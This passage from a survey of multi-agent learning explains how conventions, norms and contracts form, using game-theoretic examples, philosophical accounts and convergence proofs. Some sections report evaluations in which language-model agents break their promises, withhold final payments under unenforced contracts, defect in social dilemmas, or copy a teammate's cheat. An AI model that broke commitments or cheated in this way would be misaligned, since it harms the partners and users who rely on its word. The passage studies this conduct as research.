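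Zero-sum gifts do little in a single encounter. A robot at the charging point that gives away 2.5 points while choosing its action loses them whatever the other robot does, so it would do better to keep them. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues proved in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) that such gifts add no new pure-strategy equilibria (equilibria without randomised choices) to one-shot games. Gifts can add some when the game repeats, because an agent can then base its next move on whether it received a gift.

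Gifts can still help agents learn to reach a good equilibrium that the game already has. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each risks going hungry if the other forages instead. Learners often settle on foraging. A gift from one hunter can reduce the other's risk enough to make hunting the stag worth trying.

*History Matters* (2026) replaces gifts of reward with money. Each agent has a limited balance that it can transfer to others but that has no value as reward. An agent whose balance reaches zero can't pay anyone, so the balances record what the agents have done.

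*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) identified a further problem with treating a gift as just another action. In the paper's Escape Room game, an agent gets 10 points for leaving through a door, but only if another agent pulls a lever and loses 1 point by doing so. A gift of 2 points would make pulling the lever worthwhile and still leave the giver far ahead. However, the agent at the lever learns to respond only after receiving the gift many times. A standard learner giving the points looks for benefits within the current episode, finds none, and may stop giving.

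Yang and colleagues therefore gave each agent a separate incentive function, which sets payments to others according to what they do. Training it takes several steps. The agents play an episode, and each updates its policy using its own reward plus any payments it received. They then play again with the updated policies. The giver adjusts its incentives to increase

(its own reward from the environment in the new episode) − α × (what it paid out in the old one),

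where the researchers choose α. The giver thus learns to pay for changes in behaviour that later benefit it.

Two such agents provably converge to mutual cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In experiments, the agents consistently found the best solution to Escape Room and a nearly optimal division of labour in Cleanup. An agent that gives rewards has to predict how they will change another agent's learning. For this, the basic method relies on a perfect model of the other agents' policies and learning, although Yang and colleagues also built a version that estimates them from observation.

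These transfers resemble those in a contract because they depend on what the recipient does, but the giver has promised nothing. In Singh's terms there is no debtor, so the agent at the lever has no grounds for complaint if the transfers stop.

### Contracts between language models

Language-model agents can negotiate their own terms, so researchers no longer have to write every possible contract in advance. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models cross a small board of red and blue squares. Each move used up a chip of the square's colour, and one player started with red chips and the other with blue. The players could promise to supply chips for each other's later moves, but they could also break these promises. On average they broke 32 per cent of them, ranging from 1 per cent for Haiku 4.5 to 94 per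 cent for Qwen-3-30B.

In some games, the players could first negotiate a contract, which a judge model turned into code. The game transferred the chips automatically, and a player that lacked the chips it owed scored zero. These contracts raised the average total from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. Wyse and colleagues present the coded contracts as commitments in Singh's sense, although here the program carries out the debtor's side even if the debtor would choose not to.

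Contracts left in ordinary language worked less well. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both players finished in 79 per cent of games with coded contracts, 61 per cent with no contract, and only 46 per cent with ordinary-language contracts, which the judge interpreted at each turn. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, which was usually too few for the players to finish. But models with ordinary-language contracts proposed about half as many further trades, and when they declined a trade, they nearly always said the contract made it unnecessary. Most of these figures come from a single game per board for each model, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

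*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts with other ways of sustaining cooperation. All six language models defected throughout in one-off social dilemmas when nothing was added to the game. Contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation. Mediation lets players hand their decision to a third party that has announced in advance how it will act. Repeating the game also helped, but much less when the models kept meeting different partners.

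### Who enforces the contract?

The two most successful methods in that comparison both depend on something outside the players. The mediator has to follow its announced plan, and the contract's payments have to go through. The main objection to work on formal contracts as an account of how institutions emerge is that the researchers supply an enforcer that never fails, takes no bribes and costs nothing to run, which is arguably the hardest part of an institution to produce.

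Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge the assumption, writing that their framework has "no concept of 'breaking' a contract". They stress that agents sign voluntarily and can still take any action, since a contract only changes the reward for it. The proposer is also one of the agents rather than an extra authority. These points are a good response to the complaint that contracts amount to central control, but someone still has to transfer the rewards.

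Wyse and colleagues defend outside enforcement on the grounds that people also rely on legal systems to make their promises credible. Tewolde and colleagues argue that the alternative, training or instructing models to be more cooperative, depends on every developer and user choosing to do so. Both arguments are reasons for engineers to build enforcement into a system, but they don't show that learning agents would create it themselves.

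*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) examines how models behave when no one enforces a contract. The models played a customer or a supplier under an eleven-week catering contract and were instructed to maximise their own gain. To separate keeping a contract from negotiating one, the researchers wrote the contracts for this part themselves and paired each model with a scripted partner that complied unless the model broke the contract first.

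The models broke the contract in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when playing the customer, typically withholding the last payment once it had received all the goods. The models broke contracts about as often when the terms were easy to satisfy, so difficulty does not explain the breaches. They also understood retaliation, since they nearly always responded in kind when a scripted partner broke the contract first. But a supplier that has delivered everything has nothing left to withhold, so it can no longer deter the customer by threatening to retaliate.

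Breaches fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent of games when the researchers told the models not to break the contract first, or told them they would deal with the same partner again. The models also earned less, particularly as suppliers. Sajja and colleagues conclude that reliable contracting will need real institutional incentives, because otherwise both the agents and the people who deploy them can profit from a breach.

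## Expectations that hold a norm in place

When nobody enforced the catering contracts, the language models often broke them. Yet people keep up many practices that nobody enforces, such as shaking hands or putting the fork to the left of the plate. Philosophers and economists explain these practices by what people expect of one another. Their accounts also provide ways to tell a norm from a habit.

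### Lewis: conforming because others will

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis asked how a regularity can last without an agreement or an authority. His answer relies on coordination games like the one in the corridor, where each robot keeps right because it expects the others to. These expectations produce the behaviour that confirms them. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account as arguably still the received view in philosophy.

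The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) reproduces Lewis's definition. A regularity R, such as keeping right, is a convention in a population if, whenever its members face the situation:

- everyone conforms to R;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform to R;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that all conform to R, provided that at least all but one do;
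- everyone would prefer that all conform to some alternative, such as keeping left, provided that at least all but one did.

All of this must be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis eventually allowed occasional exceptions.

A Lewis convention is more than a Nash equilibrium, because each agent also prefers that the others not switch. In the corridor, a robot would collide with one that switched. The final condition is that another regularity would also have worked, which makes conventions arbitrary.

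Common knowledge is a demanding requirement for a robot, and some philosophers think it is too demanding even for people. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language is still conventional, because they could have learned a different one with similar effort. On Burge's view, a robot could follow a convention without representing any alternative to it.

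Lewis thought that people choose among possible conventions by looking to precedent. Guala, in *The Normativity of Lewis Conventions*, describes an experiment in which groups of three repeatedly chose between a red and a blue button and earned 10 tokens each if all three matched. Standard game theory gives each colour an equal chance and cannot predict that a group will stay with a colour once it has matched. But 93 of 141 participants chose red in the first round, probably because the red button was on the left of the screen, where people tend to look first. Most groups that had matched once went on matching.

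### Bicchieri: two kinds of expectation

Expecting the others to cooperate does not give a robot at the charging point enough reason to cooperate, because defecting against a cooperator brings the highest reward. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri therefore added a second expectation. On her account, people follow a social norm because they prefer to conform if they believe that enough others conform and that enough others think they ought to conform. She calls the first belief an empirical expectation and the second a normative expectation. A normative expectation may include the belief that others will punish a breach.

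A person's "reference network" is the set of people whose behaviour and opinions matter to them. As *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* explains, a father deciding about his daughter's marriage may care what his neighbours do and think, but not what people in distant cities do.

Normative expectations can also differ from what people privately believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Social Norms* (2011) cites a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to let a flat to an unmarried couple, but on average they thought only half of other landlords would do so. A group can therefore keep up a norm that few of its members support.

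The corridor example shows how habit, convention and social norm differ. Suppose every robot keeps right, for one of the reasons in the table. In the last row, the corridor bends to the left, so a robot can save time by cutting the corner, but this forces oncoming robots to brake.

| | Why a robot keeps right | If the others stopped keeping right | If the others kept right but did not think it had to |
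|---|---|---|---|
| **Habit** | The floor is rougher on the left | It would still keep right | It would still keep right |
| **Convention** | It wants to avoid collisions | It would move to the side they use | It would still keep right |
| **Social norm** | It expects the others to keep right and to think it should too | It would cut the corner | It would cut the corner |

Researchers can study a robot's expectations by changing what it observes, since they can't ask it about them. They can put it among robots that keep left to find out whether its behaviour depends on what the others do. To tell whether it is following a convention or a norm, they have to keep the other robots' driving the same and remove only the signs of disapproval, such as refusing to make way for a robot that cuts corners.

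A robot that responds only to penalties would not qualify as a norm follower either. If a fine is enough to make it obey regardless of what others do, its preference for obeying is not conditional in Bicchieri's sense. The newcomer in *NormGym* loses reward for each breach, so its obedience alone cannot show that it has the expectations she describes.

A norm can exist even where hardly anyone visibly follows it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving hunters among the Ik people went out alone so that they would not have to share their prey. They shared almost nothing, but they had reason to hide only if they expected others to demand a share.

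Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) varied the two expectations separately in an experiment with people. Participants divided money between themselves and someone else. The researchers told some participants how generous earlier participants had been, others how generous earlier participants thought people should be, and others both. Each kind of information affected choices when it did not conflict with the other. When the two conflicted, only the information about what people had done affected choices. Language-model agents that copy a teammate's cheat after others have accepted it may be responding to similar evidence.

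*Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* calls Bicchieri's account the dominant framework, but cautions that such experiments show how beliefs about norms vary with behaviour and do not strictly measure norms.

### When a norm changes the game

Bicchieri argues that a norm turns a social dilemma into a coordination game. In the charging point example, suppose a robot loses 3 points for defecting against a cooperator, through a penalty or some equivalent of guilt, but loses nothing for defecting against another defector. Defecting against a cooperator now brings 0 points, less than the 1 point for cooperating. Against a defector, defecting is still better because it brings −2 points, while cooperating brings −3.

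The game now has two equilibria, one in which both robots cooperate and one in which both defect. The contract from the previous section made cooperation the best choice whatever the other robot did, but here the best choice depends on what each expects. If a robot thinks its partner will cooperate with probability p, its average payoffs are

cooperate: p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

defect: 0 × p − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 2.

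The agent should cooperate only if p is greater than ½. If the loss were 5 points, a probability above ¼ would be enough. Agents can therefore have different thresholds, and a norm may collapse if some lose confidence and their defection leads others to defect too. In the encyclopedia's example, a large group of thieves moves into a scrupulously honest town, and the original residents eventually see no reason to remain honest.

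### Correlated equilibrium and the choreographer

Norms can also work without changing the payoffs. *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning* distinguishes norms that transform a game through sanctions from norms that help agents choose among its existing equilibria. Agents can use the second kind as public information when deciding what to do.

Suppose two friends want to have dinner together but prefer different restaurants. Each gets 2 points if they meet at their own favourite, 1 if they meet at the other's and 0 if they miss each other. In the equilibrium where each randomises separately, they often miss each other, and each averages only ⅔ of a point. If they let a single coin toss choose the restaurant, they always meet and each averages 1½ points. Neither can gain by ignoring the coin if the other follows it.

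The economist Robert Aumann defined a correlated equilibrium as a pattern in which agents act on signals from a common source, and none gains by ignoring its own signal while the others follow theirs. Different agents may see different signals. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the agents' actions are statistically independent.

In *Social norms as choreography*, Gintis (2010) argued that a social norm is usually the "choreographer" of a correlated equilibrium rather than a way of picking a Nash equilibrium. In his main example, drivers in a town at first keep right and yield to whoever reached the crossing first. As traffic grows, they spend much of their time stopping. Traffic lights solve the problem. The original game had no lights, so "go on green" was not a possible strategy, but adding them creates a larger game in which obeying the signals is a Nash equilibrium.

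The signal can also be something agents already notice, such as who arrived first. Gintis considers two agents that both want a territory worth v. Each can fight (hawk) or back down (dove), and losing a fight lowers an agent's payoff by w, which is more than v. Suppose v is 8 and w is 10. Without a signal, in the only equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each plays hawk 80 per cent of the time and averages 0.8. If the first to arrive always plays hawk and the other always plays dove, nobody fights and each averages 4 over many encounters. An agent that always played hawk against followers of this property norm would average only 3.5, and one that always played dove would average only 2.

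The opposite norm, under which the first to arrive gives way, avoids fights just as well. In *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*, Foley, Forber and colleagues (2018) simulated reinforcement learners that could behave differently as hosts and as visitors. When the agents visited one another at random and the payoffs were symmetric, the two norms emerged about equally often. When the agents could also learn whom to visit, they usually became aggressive as visitors and gave way as hosts, a bias that the equilibrium concept does not predict.

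Gintis preferred correlated equilibrium partly because rational players need to know a great deal about one another to reach a Nash equilibrium. Aumann had proved that if players maximise their expected payoffs and share prior beliefs about the possible situations, their choices form a correlated equilibrium. Gintis attributed these shared priors to a common culture. Artificial agents from different developers may lack them, although some simple learning rules lead to correlated equilibrium without shared priors.

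The philosopher Francesco Guala extended this idea to institutions, which he defines as "rules in equilibrium". On his account, the rules specify actions that people have reason to take if others do too, and an institution is one of several possible correlated equilibria.

### Norms as beliefs about both players

Morsky and Akçay (2019), in *Evolution of social norms and correlated equilibria*, set out to connect individuals' expectations with how norms spread through a population. Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, restated a simplified version of their theory using Markov games. A norm in this theory is a pair (P, D). The prescription P gives an agent's action for each signal it might see. The description D gives the action it should expect from the other agent for each signal the other agent might see.

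The example is a crossing where two drivers each choose to stop or go.

| Game of chicken | Stop | Go |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Go** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver does best by going while the other stops, and worst when both go. These are standard payoffs for the game of chicken. They don't model traffic realistically, because two drivers who both stopped would soon want to move.

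Morsky and Akçay classify norms by how well the prescription fits the behaviour it will meet:

- A **null norm** has a prescription that is not the best response to its own description. "Always go, and expect the other driver to go" is null, because the driver would get 0 and could get 1 by stopping. An agent ignores a null norm and plays a default strategy instead.
- A **consistent norm** has a prescription that is a best response to its description and is still one when the other agent follows the same norm. "Always go, and expect the other driver to stop" is not null, since 4 is better than 3, but it is inconsistent because two drivers who followed it would crash.
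- An **evolutionarily stable norm** can resist a small number of agents that follow other norms once everyone else has adopted it. Morsky and Akçay proved that every such norm is consistent.

The norm "Always stop, and expect the other driver to go" is also inconsistent, but its expectation is correct when the other driver always goes. Two agents can therefore be in equilibrium while following different norms. A norm's description of how others behave affects whether adopting the norm is rational, although it does not directly affect an agent's payoff.

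### When it pays to obey the light

Now suppose a light gives each driver a private signal, red or green. The norm is to stop on red, go on green and expect the other driver to do the same. With probability b, both drivers see red. Otherwise, one sees red and the other sees green, and each driver is equally likely to see green.

A driver who sees green knows that the other has red. Going brings 4 and stopping brings 3, so the driver goes. A driver who sees red can't tell what the other sees. Of all the occasions on which a driver sees red, the fraction on which the other driver also sees red is

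q = b / [b + (1 − b)/2] = 2b / (1 + b).

If the other driver follows the norm, the payoffs after a red signal are

stop: 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q

go: 4q + 0(1 − q) = 4q.

Stopping is at least as good as going only if q is at most ½, which requires b to be at most ⅓. If b were ½, a driver who saw red would average 8/3 by going and 7/3 by stopping, so the norm would break down.

If both drivers obey, each averages

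3b + 5(1 − b)/2 = 5/2 + b/2.

At the limit of b = ⅓, this is 8/3. Without a light, drivers who randomise stop half the time in the mixed equilibrium and get only 2. A light that always gave exactly one driver green would bring 2½. Sometimes showing both drivers red does better because both get 3 when both stop. But if both saw red too often, a driver with red could safely assume that the other would stop too. As in Tennenholtz's example of the two investors, uncertainty about the other agent deters violations.

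The limit depends on how tempting it is to go when the other driver stops. Puelma Touzel calls the extra payoff from doing so L, which is 4 − 3 = 1 here. When the light never shows two greens, obeying is rational only if

b ≤ 1 / (1 + 2L).

If L were 2, b could be no higher than 1/5.

At b = ⅓, a driver who always goes averages 8/3 against obedient drivers, the same as obedient drivers average against one another. But two drivers who always go get nothing when they meet, while an obedient driver who meets one still averages ⅔. A few drivers who always go would therefore do slightly worse overall than obedient drivers, so the norm is stable against them.

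### How such a norm could spread

Puelma Touzel used replicator dynamics to model how norms compete. If xₙ is the share of agents that follow norm n, it changes at the rate

dxₙ/dt = xₙ(fₙ − f̄),

where fₙ is the norm's average payoff in the current population and f̄ is the average across all agents. Norms that earn more than average spread. One interpretation is that agents meet in pairs, compare payoffs and adopt the more successful norm.

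With L = ½ and b = ½, almost every starting population came to obey the light. With stronger temptation and a lower b, a substantial share adopted the opposite norm of going on red and stopping on green. This norm does worse than obeying the light, because two drivers who see red both go and crash, but it can still be stable. The mixed equilibrium was also technically stable, but changing about one agent in a thousand was enough to dislodge it.

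This model explains how a norm can take over, but not how agents invent one. Puelma Touzel supplied the light, its probabilities and the competing responses. An extension removes the external light by letting agents use actions from the previous round as signals, so the correlation comes from the population's own behaviour. But the agents still choose among norms that the theorist has listed, and they already treat the signal as a suggestion about what to do.

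The signals need no inherent meaning. In *How superstitions spread* (2019), Morsky compared them to made-up superstitions that become socially real because everybody follows them. He and Akçay hoped to test whether people would invent such beliefs if researchers did not provide any.

### Do these accounts leave out the "ought"?

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that people could satisfy all of Lewis's conditions without thinking that anyone ought to conform. She imagined a community where everyone takes tea at four and everyone knows this. When Sally invites Charles to tea at five, he is a little surprised but sees nothing improper in it, so Gilbert would not call tea at four a convention. But she thought a social circle might still have a convention of sending thank-you notes after almost everyone had stopped. She traced the "ought" to a joint commitment that no member can abandon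 alone.

Lewis had partly anticipated this objection. He argued that if conforming suits both a person's own preferences and other people's, and others have reason to expect it, then other things being equal that person ought to conform. Others are likely to criticise or distrust a person who doesn't. Gilbert replied that this may show that conventions tend to become norms, but not that an "ought" is part of what makes them conventions.

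Guala tested the disagreement by changing the button game after nine ordinary rounds. He told one player in each group that matching would now earn everyone 200 tokens, but choosing the other colour would earn that player 300 and leave the other two with nothing. The others did not know this when they chose. Only 29 per cent of the players who could gain by deviating did so, compared with 68 per cent in a one-off game with the same choice but no shared history.

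Guala concluded that repeated play gives a convention a normative force of its own, beyond self-interest and general rules about fairness or helping others. Habit seems an unlikely explanation, because people did not deviate significantly more after facing the temptation four times. Another possible explanation is that nine successful rounds made people care more about their partners or feel that they owed them something.

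That possibility fits Valkovic's (2018) argument in *Normativity in Lewis' and Bicchieri's Accounts of Conventions and Norms* that self-interest and independent moral principles already account for the "ought" of conventions. Valkovic finds it unclear what a further kind of normativity would be. Marmor (1996) rejects Gilbert's alternative too, arguing in *On convention* that joint acceptance does not explain what reason people have to conform. Gilbert (2008) allows in *Social convention revisited* that her account and Lewis's may each describe an important phenomenon, even if only hers captures the everyday idea of a convention.

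Guala's test would be hard to interpret with reinforcement learners. His participants understood the new payoffs before choosing, but a robot that had never encountered them might keep matching only because it had not yet learned that deviating brought a higher reward.

Gintis offers a different reason why norms might need a sense of obligation. A choreographer may not know everything that affects an agent's incentives. In his example, a police force rewards officers for reporting crimes, but an officer may be offered a larger bribe to keep quiet. If the reward is worth 10 and the bribe 14, a purely self-interested officer takes the bribe, but an officer who values honesty at more than 4 still files the report.

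A designer could give robots a similar disposition by adding a fixed bonus for obeying traffic signals. This might stop a robot from running a red light when it had an urgent delivery that the light could not detect. But Bicchieri and Sontuoso's *Game theoretic accounts of norms* distinguishes such fixed dispositions from social norms, which depend on what people expect of one another. A large enough bonus would keep the robot stopping at red even after every other robot had quit.

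## Proofs that learning reaches a shared convention

Once every robot keeps right, none gains by switching, so the convention lasts. This doesn't show whether robots that start on different sides will ever agree. Researchers have proved that some learning rules lead to a shared convention, and in some cases they can also say which convention and how soon. The answers vary a great deal with the learning rule.

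### Highest cumulative reward

In their 1997 paper, Shoham and Tennenholtz looked for a rule that a designer could install before knowing what the agents would need to agree on. They imagined factory robots that have worked for five years when a new batch of parts arrives. The robots can join the parts with either of two attachments, but if two robots choose different ones, a costly conversion is needed. The attachments are only three years old, so the designer could not have mentioned them in the program. The rule therefore can't refer to actions by name. It also can't single out particular robots, since robots come and go. Each robot must follow the rule using only its own experience.

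At each step of their model, chance picks two of the n agents, with every pair equally likely, and they play the game once. Each agent follows a rule called highest cumulative reward:

1. For each action, add up the payoffs it brought over the last m steps.
2. If the other action has a higher total than the current one, switch to it.
3. Otherwise, keep the current action.

An action the agent has not tried within its memory has a total of zero. Here is how a robot in the corridor might apply the rule if it gets 1 point for matching the other robot's side and −1 for a mismatch.

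| Meeting | Robot's side | Other robot's side | Payoff | Total for right | Total for left | Next side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 0 | Right |
| 2 | Right | Left | −1 | 0 | 0 | Right |
| 3 | Right | Left | −1 | −1 | 0 | Left |
| 4 | Left | Left | 1 | −1 | 1 | Left |
| 5 | Left | Right | −1 | −1 | 0 | Left |

The robot has met three robots on the left and two on the right, and it keeps left. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that in the corridor game, the rule always favours the side where the robot has met more robots. Learning from reward therefore leads to the same choice as copying the majority, although the robot looks only at its own payoffs.

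They proved that the rule leads to a convention in any game of the following form that meets four conditions.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | x, x | u, v |
| **B** | v, u | y, y |

None of the four payoffs may be zero. At least one of x and y must be positive, and at least one of u and v must be negative. If x and y are both positive, they must be equal. The corridor and the charging point both meet these conditions. Under these conditions, agents that reach a convention never leave it, and for any probability below 1, there is some number of steps after which they will have reached one with at least that probability.

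The proof relies on lucky runs of meetings and requires agents that forget. Suppose two robots that already keep to the same side meet only each other until all the others have forgotten their past. One of the two then meets the others one at a time, returning to its partner after each meeting. Any robot on the opposite side loses a point, has nothing else in its memory, and switches. Such a run is very unlikely, but it is possible from any starting point, so it will happen eventually.

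### Why the rule can lead to cooperation

At the charging point, a robot that knows the payoffs and chooses its best response will always defect, but robots that choose the action with the highest cumulative reward end up cooperating. When everyone defects, both robots lose 2 points at each meeting. The total for defecting soon turns negative, so a robot with no recent memory of cooperating tries cooperation. If it meets a defector, it loses 3 points and may return to defecting. But if two robots trying cooperation meet, each gains a point. Once the whole group cooperates, every meeting adds to the total for cooperating, and nothing prompts a robot to try defecting.

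This result depends on which payoffs are negative. If we add 4 to every payoff, the robots' incentives stay the same, but mutual defection gives each robot 2 instead of −2. In a group of defectors, the total for defecting would keep growing and no robot would ever try cooperating. Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledged that some readers would find this dependence jarring, and suggested that agents might measure payoffs against their own past average.

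The result also depends on robots comparing total points. Suppose a robot in a cooperative group defects once by accident and gets 3 points. If it remembers cooperating ten times for 1 point each, its total for cooperating is 10, so it goes back to cooperating. If it compared averages, it would find 3 for defecting and 1 for cooperating, and would switch to defecting. Standard reinforcement learners estimate something closer to an average and deliberately try alternatives, so we shouldn't expect them to cooperate for the same reason.

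Finally, every agent has to use the rule. A robot that always defected would gain 3 points from each cooperator it met, and the cooperator would lose 3.

Even when all these assumptions hold, agents may take too long to start cooperating. In simulations of the cooperation game, Shoham and Tennenholtz found the rule so inefficient that they called it useless for most practical applications.

### How quickly a convention can form

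The results for the corridor game were much better. Shoham and Tennenholtz first proved a limit on how fast any rule could be if agents learn only from their own meetings. An agent that starts on the wrong side can't correct this until it has met another agent, so the group can't reach a shared convention until nearly every agent has had a meeting. The last few agents take the longest to get one, just as the last few picture cards take a collector the longest to find.

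After t meetings, the chance that a particular agent has not yet taken part is about e<sup>−2t/n</sup>. The expected number of agents still waiting is therefore

n × e<sup>−2t/n</sup>,

which falls below one only when t is greater than ½ n ln n. This is about 230 meetings for 100 agents and about 46,000 for 10,000 agents. The number of meetings therefore has to grow at least in proportion to n log n.

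They then simulated 100 agents that started on random sides, and counted how many of 4,000 runs produced broad agreement within a set number of meetings. The longer the agents waited between updates, the fewer runs succeeded, even though waiting might be expected to help by keeping agents from reacting to every chance encounter.

Forgetting sometimes helped agents agree. When agents remembered everything, more than 85 per cent of them agreed within 800 meetings in 3,010 of the runs. When they wiped their memory each time they changed sides, the same level of agreement was reached in 3,298 runs. Old experiences are misleading because they come from a population that has since changed. Too little memory also hurt, because agents then reacted to too few meetings. The best window covered the last 2n to 3n meetings in the whole population. With a window of 3n, all the agents agreed in fewer than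 3n log n meetings, so the time grew no faster than the theoretical minimum.

When agents updated less than about once every 100 steps, they did better if they cleared their memory at each update. Adding more possible conventions slowed agreement only modestly. Shoham and Tennenholtz had to more than quadruple the number of possible conventions to halve the number of successful runs.

### Adaptive play and the effect of mistakes

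The convergence theorem requires x and y to be equal if both are positive, so it excludes games in which one convention has a higher payoff than another. One such game is the stag hunt, in which a hunter who goes after hare always gets 3, while a stag hunter gets 4 with a partner and nothing alone.

| Stag hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The economist Peyton Young developed a model that covers this case. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, showed how a group can learn to coordinate with little rationality and no common knowledge. In his model, known as adaptive play, agents drawn from a large population play the game in each round. Each agent does the following:

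1. It looks at k rounds drawn at random from the last m.
2. It assumes that its partner will choose each action as often as agents in that role did in the sample.
3. It picks the action with the highest expected payoff. With a small probability ε, it picks an action at random instead.

Suppose first that agents never make mistakes. *Nash equilibrium selection by convention* (Bokrantz, 2010), a student essay on Young's model, explains why the samples have to be incomplete. Two robots meet at a narrow door, where one has to yield and the other has to go. If both study the same complete record and have the same payoffs, they may both yield, then both go, and so on forever. If they see different samples, they may choose differently, and one successful crossing can lead to more.

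With small enough samples, agents are certain to reach a convention in any "weakly acyclic" game. In such a game, from any starting point, some sequence of best responses leads to an equilibrium in which no agent randomises. The stag hunt is weakly acyclic, and the convention a group reaches in it depends on the group's early history.

If agents sometimes make mistakes, no convention is permanent, because enough mistakes close together can overturn it. But some conventions are easier to overturn than others. Let μ<sup>ε</sup>(z) be the share of time that the population spends in state z over the very long run. Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, calls a state stochastically stable if

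lim<sub>ε→0</sub> μ<sup>ε</sup>(z) > 0.

When mistakes become extremely rare, often only one convention still prevails in the population for a noticeable share of the time.

In the stag hunt, an agent that expects its partner to hunt stag with probability p gets 4p on average from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, so it should hunt stag only if p is at least ¾. Suppose agents sample ten past rounds. If everyone has been hunting stag, three mistaken hare hunts in a sample are enough to make hare the better choice, since 4 × 0.7 is 2.8, which is less than 3. While the three mistakes remain in the record, other agents may sample them and hunt hare too, which adds more hare hunts to the record. If everyone has been hunting hare, a sample must contain eight mistaken stag hunts to make stag the better choice.

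If agents choose the wrong animal 1 per cent of the time, the probability of three mistakes in a row is one in a million, and the probability of eight in a row is one in 10¹⁶. The waiting times also depend on memory and on which rounds agents sample, but as mistakes become rarer, the difference between three and eight mistakes matters more than either. In the long run, the population nearly always hunts hare, although everyone would get more by hunting stag.

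Game theorists call hare "risk-dominant". In a game with two actions and two such equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. Each player loses 3 points by deviating from the hare equilibrium and only 1 by deviating from the stag equilibrium, so the products are 9 for hare and 1 for stag.

Agents may also make a mistake less often when it would lose them more payoff. *The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) describes a version in which an agent chooses action x with a probability proportional to e<sup>βU(x)</sup>, where U(x) is the total payoff from playing x against the others, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. For the stag hunt, the long-run probability of any state is then proportional to e<sup>βρ</sup>, where ρ is a sum over all pairs that adds 1 for each pair hunting stag, 3 for each pair hunting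 hare and 0 for each mismatched pair. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so ρ is 45 if all hunt stag and 135 if all hunt hare. With β at 0.1, the population is about 8,100 times as likely to be all hunting hare as all hunting stag. Hunting hare is therefore favored even when mistakes are fairly common.

### When the better convention wins

Hare hunting prevails because a hare hunter doesn't need a partner. Suppose instead that catching a hare also takes two hunters, so that two hunters who choose different animals both get nothing. Hunting stag is now better if 4p is greater than 3(1 − p), which requires p to be above 3/7. With samples of ten, five mistakes can overturn the hare convention, but overturning the stag convention takes six, so the population mostly hunts stag.

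Young proved in 1996 that this process selects an efficient convention in every game where players who fail to match get nothing. A convention is efficient if no alternative is better for everyone. The process also tends to select conventions that are not too bad for any group. In his example, men and women settle who controls property in a marriage. Sole ownership gives the owner 5 and the other partner 1, while joint ownership gives each 3. Someone who gets 1 will propose joint ownership once more than a quarter of potential partners do so. Under joint ownership, someone will demand sole ownership only if more than three eighths of potential partners would accept it. Joint ownership is therefore the hardest of the three arrangements to overturn.

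A small change in how agents sample their memory can also alter the result. Bokrantz describes a variant by Hurkens in which an agent may draw the same past round more than once. One mistake can then fill an entire sample and may be enough to overturn either convention in the stag hunt. Both conventions are then stochastically stable, so the model no longer predicts which one will prevail in the long run.

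### What learning from regret guarantees

A different group of results concerns agents that repeatedly play the same game with the same partners. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, proposed a rule called regret matching. Suppose an agent has just played action j. For each alternative k, it asks how much more it would have earned if it had played k every time it played j. It averages this over all t rounds so far. If the result is positive, it is the regret R<sub>t</sub>(j, k), and otherwise the regret is zero. The agent switches to k with probability

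R<sub>t</sub>(j, k) / μ,

where μ is a fixed number large enough to leave some chance of repeating j.

Suppose a driver at the crossing from the previous section has stopped in 10 of 20 rounds, and the other driver stopped in 6 of those 10. Stopping earned 3 points in each of those 6 rounds and 1 in each of the other 4, or 22 in all. Going would have earned 4 points in each of the 6 and nothing in the other 4, or 24. The regret is the 2-point difference divided by 20 rounds, or 0.1. If μ is 10, a driver that has just stopped has a 0.1/10, or 1 per cent, chance of going next time.

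Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if every agent uses this rule, the long-run frequencies of joint actions almost surely converge to the set of correlated equilibria, in which no agent gains by ignoring its signal. The agents don't need an outside signal such as a traffic light, because the history they have all seen can serve as a common signal. The proof uses the fact that the frequencies approach this set exactly when all regrets approach zero.

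At the charging point, this guarantee leads to defection. Whenever a robot cooperated, it would have earned more by defecting, so its regret can disappear only if it stops cooperating almost entirely. Regret matching and highest cumulative reward are both simple rules that learn from past payoffs, yet they lead to opposite conventions in the same game.

In the corridor, the guarantee does not pick out one convention. The set of correlated equilibria includes always keeping right, always keeping left and any mixture of the two in which the robots make the same choice each time. Average play can approach this set without settling on one point in it. Hart and Mas-Colell note that average play must either converge to an equilibrium without randomisation, such as keeping right, or keep falling slightly outside the set.

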